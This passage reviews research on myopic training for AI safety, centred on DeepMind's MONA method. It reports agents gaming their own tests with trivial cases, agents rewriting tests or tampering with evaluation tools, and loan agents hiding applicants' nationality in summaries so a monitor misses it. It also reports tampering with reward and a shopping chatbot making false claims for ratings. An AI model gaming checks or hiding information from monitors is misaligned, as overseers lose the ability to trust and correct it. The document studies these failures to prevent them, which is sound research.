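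Ngo replied that a person giving rewards would also have noticed the circling and stopped rewarding it. Shah basically agreed, but thought that people are better at giving approval than reward, and cited work on COACH. Neither mentioned that the people who trained robots for Knox and Stone and virtual dogs for Ho and colleagues had kept creating positive circuits, which also supports Shah's view. But those trainers already knew the right moves, and Ngo was mainly concerned with agents that find strategies nobody has thought of. For such agents, he expected it to be much easier to recognize a good outcome than to rate each action along the way.

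Shah replied that the overseer could be a person working with AI systems rather than a lone human, and so could be more capable than the agent in training even if the agent were superhuman. By the end, they agreed that they differed on whether an overseer can judge actions other than by estimating how good their consequences are. Shah thought it could, since people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. For example, many people reject killing one person to save five others with the organs, and he doubted that they do so by predicting outcomes.

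Another exchange showed that γ alone doesn't determine how far ahead an agent's incentives extend. Shah suggested that the overseer could watch a whole run and then rate each action in it, so that myopic training wouldn't require judging actions before seeing their results. Ngo pointed out that this reintroduces the risk of manipulation. If a series of actions leads the overseer to believe that the final state is wonderful, the overseer will rate all of them highly, and training will reinforce the whole series. The learning algorithm still has γ = 0, but the overseer has done the credit assignment that the optimizer would otherwise have done. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and considered it worth exploring because it reduces the handicap, though it leaves more room for manipulation.

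Christiano acknowledged a slower version of the same leak in a discussion of one of his essays. Overseers sometimes approve of an action because similar actions have turned out well before, and he didn't think they could do without that kind of reasoning. Suppose one of an agent's measures to protect a network happens to disable the alarm. The overseer sees no alarms, concludes that the measure works and approves of it next time. Earlier results therefore shape the ratings, even though the overseer rates each action before seeing its result.

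Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, defended a different kind of myopic training, in which the overseer writes her own answer and the score measures only how closely the model's answer matches hers. She never evaluates the model's output, so making it persuasive doesn't raise the score. Ngo called this a reasonable point but didn't expect such imitation to compete with other methods. Hubinger cared more about whether a model thinks myopically than about how it was trained, and thought non-myopic training could plausibly produce one that does.

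The researcher Abram Demski proposed defining myopic training by its intended result: small errors in the training signal don't lead to huge errors in outcomes. This definition is closer than γ = 0 to what the advocates wanted, but it is much harder to check. Ngo ended up favouring a largely non-myopic process with some myopic supervision added.

### Tampering within a single step

Ngo conceded that myopia has one advantage. If an agent finds that it can raise its own score by tampering at certain times, it will work toward reaching those times if it is far-sighted, but not if it is myopic. He doubted that this would matter, because an agent is unlikely to discover such tampering by accident and, if it does tamper, probably already intended to.

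Myopia doesn't help when tampering brings an immediate reward. Christiano's design has this weakness, and Uesato and colleagues tried to fix it with a method they call decoupled approval. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, called the query. Training then makes only the query more or less likely, according to the feedback.

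Suppose the agent can Work, which deserves an approval of 1, or Tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. The agent currently chooses each half the time.

| | Average feedback for Work | Average feedback for Tamper | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the action taken, γ = 0 | 1 | 10 | Tamper |
| Decoupled approval, γ = 0 | 6 | 5 | Work |

In the second row, half of all queries arrive while the agent is tampering, whichever action the query is about. Both averages therefore rise by 5, and the true difference of 1 remains. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that, for a policy-gradient algorithm, tampering doesn't change the expected update if it adds the same amount to the feedback for every query. The individual updates are noisier, since each score may or may not include the extra 10. Their Q-learning version needs a correction for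 how often the agent asks about each action, and without that correction the agent can end up tampering.

They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering. Standard reinforcement learning agents tampered, whereas the decoupled agents avoided it and still did the task well. The results show that an agent can learn to avoid tampering from approval that doesn't account for the possibility of tampering. However, the approval came from a program that already accounted for long-term consequences, so the results don't show that people could supply such approval.

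The proof doesn't cover tampering that affects some queries more than others, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering do this. The proof would cover flattery that made the overseer more generous about everything, but not Ngo's propaganda if it made the overseer approve specifically of actions that give AI more power.

Decoupling changes which action the feedback applies to. It does not affect the horizon, which is short in this method only because the designers set γ = 0.

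### Marking each step of a solution

In process supervision, a related idea for language models, a judge marks every step of the model's reasoning, whereas outcome supervision scores only the final answer. Uesato and co-workers studied process supervision on maths word problems in 2022. The term refers only to what the judge marks, not to how far ahead the optimizer looks.

Suppose a judge gives +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one. A correct solution in four steps totals 4, while a ten-step attempt with two errors totals 6. An optimizer that maximizes the sum with γ = 1 will therefore favor the longer, wrong attempt, for the same reason that far-sighted robots went in loops. In this case, process supervision changes what the developer rewards without shortening the optimizer's horizon.

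If training reinforces each step only by its own mark, the horizon is one step, and the two errors count against the model wherever they occur. But a step that is true but pointless still gets +1, so training gives the model no incentive to finish. The judge could instead give 0 to steps that advance the solution and −1 to all others. This works with either horizon if the judge can tell which steps will help.

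A judge who marks the first step before seeing the second has to rely on foresight. Reading the whole solution first can make the marks more accurate, but it also lets later steps influence the mark for the first, so a model could learn to write an ending that makes a bad beginning look good.

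## MONA: optimizing one step for a forward-looking approval

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed approval of single actions into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on language models. In MONA, an overseer rates each action by how useful it looks for the future. Training credits the action with its immediate reward and that rating, but not with anything that happens later.

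MONA targets multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. The hack is multi-step if no single step would be enough to earn the score. For example, students who set their own exam could write easy questions and then answer them correctly. Developers usually notice hacks and correct the reward, but Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method that would work even when nobody notices the hack.

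### Replacing future reward with a forecast

In a state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. MONA removes the second term, which amounts to setting γ = 0, and puts approval in its place:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. For example, an agent might choose between Take (1 now) and Wait (10 after five steps). An overseer who knows about the 10 can give Wait an approval of 9.5 and Take an approval of 0, so the agent waits. An overseer who doesn't know about it gives both actions 0, so the agent takes the 1.

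An ordinary learner with γ = 0.99 could find the 10 by trial and error whether or not the overseer knew about it. The MONA agent misses the 10 if it is a useful discovery, but also has no incentive to pursue it if it comes from a hack that nobody foresaw.

An overseer can put a lot of work into a rating. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using hand-written rules, a model fitted to human preferences, or even a research project. The agent could also explain its action before the overseer rates it. One rating can cover both terms, so a developer doesn't have to separate them. But the rating should not depend on what actually happened after the action.

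Two theorems in the paper's appendix show how well such an agent could perform. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, the two terms add up to the optimal action value and the agent behaves optimally. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from the next state, the agent does at least as well as that expert. For example, if a chess player knew exactly how likely she was to win from any position, an agent that always moved to the position she rated highest would win at least as often as she does, because she sometimes picks a worse move. Both results assume exact ratings, which people can't give.

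### Which states the agent has an incentive to control

The safety argument uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each event to whatever it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over an event if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that event, to a reward that counts toward the decision. Let s₁ be the state that an action produces and s₂ and s₃ the states after it, each with its own reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one such chain is

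action → s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → r₃

so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode. With MONA, only the immediate reward and approval for the current action count, and the chains are short:

action → s₁ → rᴵ

action → s₁ → rᴬ

From this, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has a control incentive over the state s₁, its immediate reward, and the approval it receives, but not over any later state or reward.

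The proof takes only a few lines because the diagram already contains most of the conclusion, so the result applies to actual training only to the extent that the diagram describes it accurately. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for instance by making a rater believe the action will turn out well.

The theorem describes what training rewards, not what the trained model will do. A model could still pursue long-term goals it acquired in some other way, as Ngo argued in 2020. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and offer no guarantee against it.

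### Tests that are too easy

Two of the three main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In each task, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted toward the first. To train with MONA, the researchers cut each episode into two one-step episodes before updating the model.

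In the first task, the agent read a short programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem came with 10 to 20 separate tests, which the researchers used to measure the agent's real performance.

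The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both get full marks for correctness, and that the agent's code would pass 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Leaving out the length penalty, the rewards would be as follows.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
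| Reward for the code | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit for test-writing, ordinary training with γ = 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Credit for test-writing, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests. MONA removes that incentive without penalizing them, though it would still slightly favour trivial tests if they were more likely to be correct.

The researchers ran each method ten times. Agents trained the ordinary way did very well on the tests they wrote but badly on the researchers' tests. After about 500 training steps, they typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, one agent tested only an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged.

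The MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but higher on the researchers' tests, and they kept improving throughout training. They had tried the shortcut during training, so lack of exposure doesn't explain why they avoided it.

Two design choices make it hard to say how large the effect would be elsewhere. The model was already too good at these problems to improve, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. Without that instruction, ordinary training still produced the shortcut, but MONA taught the model nothing new. The length penalty also took between 0.2 and 1 off the reward for a typical answer, when passing every test earned only 1. This favored very short code, which could pass when the tests were trivial.

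### Loan decisions and a monitor

In the second task, the agent summarized an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. The agent was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. A monitor, also a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at it.

The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality 100%. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that used cash flow alone could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a clearly higher score would be a sign that it was using nationality.

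Over five runs with each method, ordinary training produced nearly perfect scores, while MONA's were close to 0.4. The monitor gave both kinds of agent almost no penalty (less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agents did much worse, but the MONA agents' scores barely moved. The ordinary agents' summaries had therefore conveyed nationality without the monitor detecting it.

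Removing the penalty for mentioning nationality would probably not have prevented the agents from hiding it. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary agent still concealed it. They think the original model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this affected what the agent tried during training.

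To check whether the hack depended on both steps, the researchers also had a copy of the original model make the decisions from the trained agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training, the agent did only slightly better than this copy, so the hack needed little coordination between summary and decision. The gap later widened because the agent had learned to write summaries that it could interpret better than the original model could.

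### Horizons between one step and a whole episode

A designer doesn't have to choose between one step and a whole episode. With what Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia, the agent counts immediate rewards for M steps and relies on approval for everything after that. With M = 3, it maximizes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + rᴬ

where the first three terms are immediate rewards and rᴬ is the approval. In their gridworld experiments, M = 1 is MONA, and setting M to the length of the episode gives ordinary training.

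With γ = 0.9 and no cutoff, a reward 20 steps away keeps 12% of its weight, so a large enough reward could still change the agent's decision. A cutoff of M = 10 gives that reward no direct weight. The reward may still affect the decision indirectly, because rewards beyond the current window shape the agent's later choices, including some inside the window. Farquhar and colleagues say this effect is hard to predict, though they expect it to be less harmful than optimizing the distant rewards directly.

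They varied M in Camera Dropbox, a grid of 16 squares with two boxes, a hole, and a camera that watches the hole. Each box the agent pushes into the hole earns 1, and each step costs 0.01. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, or after 50 steps. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. If the intended route takes 5 steps and the hack takes 15, their returns are 0.95 and 1.85.

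The researchers based the approval on the values of states under the best policy for a corrected reward, which gave −1 for each box after the first. With this approval, the agent with M = 1 pushed in one box and stopped. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera.

They tried several variations:

- With no approval at all, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task, but MONA avoided hacking better than it did with very noisy approval.
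- When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, the horizon could be longer before hacking appeared.
- MONA also corrected an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training. It learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

In these tests, the overseer's approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. The tests are good evidence about the incentives that different horizons create, but weak evidence that a person could supply that approval.

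It is also unclear how often the code added approval at longer horizons. The formula for M-step myopia adds it once, but in the description of the gridworld algorithm, the researchers add it to the reward and then run M updates. If the code added a forecast of the future at every update, it would count the same future more than once whenever M was above 1. The results for M = 1 would not change.

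A longer horizon doesn't always increase total reward either. In an example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and 0, 9 and −100 on the other would produce these totals. The first agent would choose the good path because 1 is more than 0, while the second would choose the bad path because its first two rewards add up to 9 rather than −9. Similarly, a short-sighted agent could find a hack by accident if setting it up happened to earn reward immediately.

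Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to lead them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but eventually bid up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame problems with the learning set-up. Still, the result shows that a long horizon doesn't always produce a hack when one is available.

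### When approval depends on the outcome

The rule against using outcomes forbids letting a model finish the task and using the result as the approval. An overseer must instead predict where an action will lead. Lang and colleagues did something similar to the forbidden method in their dialogue experiments, where they continued each conversation to the end before judging a reply.

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary. The hack came back even though the agent's training still covered only one step. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality.

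The reason is that the approval now depended on a decision made after the summary, so the causal diagram contained a path from the summary through that decision to the reward. Freezing the second model removed any incentive for the agent to coordinate with its later self, but the agent could still exploit the frozen model's tendencies.

How much the approval depends on outcomes is therefore a central design choice. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

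| Basis for the approval | What could go wrong, or what it costs |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a successful hack, and the overseer may approve it unknowingly |
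| The overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulator | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator earn approval |
| The agent finishes the task for real, and the overseer copies the resulting credit | This is the same as ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting an action's usefulness will often be the right choice, because evaluating a plan is easier than coming up with one. They place the approval in their main experiments in this category. A prediction market might be more accurate but less safe. In the loan task, traders could notice that a summary conveyed nationality and correctly predict a high score without telling the overseer why. Farquhar and colleagues based the order of the list on reasoning about incentives, and they leave testing it in a realistic setting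 to others.

The overseer may still need to see a little of what each action leads to. In the discussion of a post about Farquhar and colleagues' paper, a member of the team considers an agent that books restaurant tables on a computer. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" instead of "Book". The team member would show the overseer the screen that appears right after each action, which should prevent many such mistakes and seems safe.

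The size of a step also matters. If a single click is too small to judge usefully, a step could contain perhaps a hundred clicks. But MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside one step, so a step has to be small enough that the overseer can evaluate it and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small that would be for a strongly superhuman system.

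### The case for judging in hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* for showing raters more of the outcome. They were concerned about chatbots that give advice, such as shopping assistants. Customers who rate the conversation as soon as it ends have to guess how satisfied they will be with what they buy. The chatbot can influence that guess, so it can raise its rating by overselling a product.

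Their method has a language model simulate what the customer decides and how the purchase turns out, and the rater gives feedback only after seeing the result. Liang and colleagues say that an inaccurate simulation can still be useful if its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. In that case, the chatbot can't raise its rating by distorting the simulation.

In their main experiment, Llama-2-7B advised simulated shoppers who couldn't see the full details of three products. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shoppers and simulated the outcomes. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when a suitable product was available for $800 scored 0.8.

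When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while this score fell below zero. With simulated hindsight, both rose, and the score ended above zero. In one example, where no product had 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. A study with human participants also found improvements in both measures.

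Farquhar and colleagues class the problem this method addresses as single-step reward hacking, because a misleading reply can raise its own rating immediately. MONA does not remove that incentive. Hindsight corrects it but also makes the reward depend on later events, which is how the hack returned in the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues expect that, for future superhuman models, it will be safer to use foresight and deal with single-step hacking by other means, such as tools that help people evaluate a model's work.

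The better approach probably depends on what the rater can recognize. A shopper can tell that a television lacks 8K resolution, so seeing the outcome exposes the false claim. In the loan task, a forbidden method produced accurate decisions, so seeing the outcome made the summary look better than it should have. Liang and colleagues' results are good evidence for hindsight when the outcome is easy to judge, but they don't show that hindsight is safe when a good-looking outcome can hide a bad method.

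### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because it isn't maximizing total reward. This loss is worth accepting only if the measured reward is a poor guide to what people want. A move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. Farquhar and colleagues still think a MONA agent could be superhuman, because it could work faster than people or think of new plans and explain them.

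Even in the programming task, an agent could still hack within one step by writing code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. In their post, Farquhar and colleagues report that some agents did this, although the length penalty made it a poor strategy in the final version of the task. They think such hacks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones and less dangerous, because a single step gives an agent less opportunity to interfere with its evaluation. This practical judgement depends on the developer choosing suitable steps.

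The researchers who proposed MONA did not recommend it for the systems of 2025. They thought multi-step hacking was still rare enough for developers to detect and correct, and they advised more monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even occasional hidden failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. Training against a weak monitor can select for behaviour that the monitor misses, which they compared to a weak antibiotic selecting for resistant bacteria.

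The case for relying on patches looks weaker in 2026. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) conclude that "ad-hoc patches are insufficient" and describe agents that rewrite tests or tamper with the tools used to evaluate them. Desai and colleagues also saw agents try to exploit the scoring of long software projects. But these findings don't show that agents trained with MONA would remain capable enough to be useful on such long tasks.

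MONA would change little for chatbots whose training already optimizes one reply at a time. For them, it mainly implies that developers should be careful about extending the horizon over a whole conversation. Training would have to change much more for an agent that learns from the final result of a long project, because someone, or a model that could do so reliably, would need to rate thousands of steps.

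### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested whether a learned model could supply the approval. Heath first confirmed the original contrast in the DeepMind team's released data, where ordinary training ended with agents hacking 91.5% of the time and behaving as intended 7.7% of the time, while MONA with exact approval ended at 0% and 99.9%. Heath repackaged the code and reproduced the simpler tabular version, but these percentages come from the original runs and aren't an independent replication.

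Heath then fitted two classifiers to recorded behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so an action with estimates of 0.7 and 0.2 would get 0.5. Heath varied the horizon (one or four steps), the amount of data for the classifiers, and how their probabilities were calibrated.

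| | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released data | 0% | 99.9% |
| Best run with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

In the best run with learned approval, which used a one-step horizon, the agent never hacked but also rarely did the task. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training. The run had 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length episodes, whereas the original experiments used around a million steps. An agent that can barely push a box into the hole has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the approval was safe. Most of the new results also come from single runs.

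Another problem is that one of the classifiers had to learn from examples of hacking. MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize the hack, so even success with these classifiers would have left the hardest case untested. A more demanding experiment would train the approval model without labelling which behaviour was a hack, and would keep training the agent until it could reliably do the task.

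Few other tests of MONA seem to have been published. In the discussion of the post by Farquhar and colleagues, one of them writes that they had tried more realistic tasks at the start of the project but found it hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. The core team had since moved on to other work and hoped others would continue.

### How MONA differs from TAMER

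TAMER also uses γ = 0 and relies on a person to judge where an action will lead. In MONA's notation, the trainer's key presses supply rᴬ, and the task supplies no immediate reward.

Knox and Stone set γ to 0, at first because longer horizons seemed redundant and later because they kept robots from reaching the goal. Farquhar and colleagues shorten the horizon because a far-sighted agent may become too good at earning reward, using methods the overseer can't evaluate.

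| | TAMER | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent maximizes | The trainer's predicted reward for one action | Immediate reward and approval for one action |
| What a long horizon can lead to | The agent fails to finish the task | The agent scores well by an undesired method |
| Whether the judge would notice | Usually, by watching the agent | Possibly not |
| Main cost of γ = 0 | The trainer has to guide every move | The agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand |

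Yet the two failures have the same structure. The robot that paced back and forth in the corridor combined two steps to earn reward in a way nobody wanted, which is a multi-step reward hack by Farquhar and colleagues' definition. The trainer could at least see that the robot had not reached the goal, while the loan monitor detected nothing wrong with the summaries.

MONA still does not derive directly from TAMER. Farquhar and colleagues cite MacGlashan's work for the finding that human feedback often contains foresight, Knox's for the idea that it can resemble an advantage, and Knox and Stone's for optimizing it myopically. They describe these findings as "complementary to our work" and add that the earlier work does not focus on reward hacking. They also thank Knox for reviewing a draft, but they don't present this research as the origin of their method.

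Farquhar and colleagues trace the idea behind MONA to Christiano's approval-directed agents. In the discussion of their post, one of them recalls getting it from Christiano or his essays, and also from Jonathan Uesato, who had probably got it from Christiano too. The earlier research on human trainers supports one of MONA's assumptions, that people can judge an action partly by where it will lead. But those trainers were teaching tasks they understood, such as walking to a goal, and MONA would need overseers to do the same for agents more capable than themselves.
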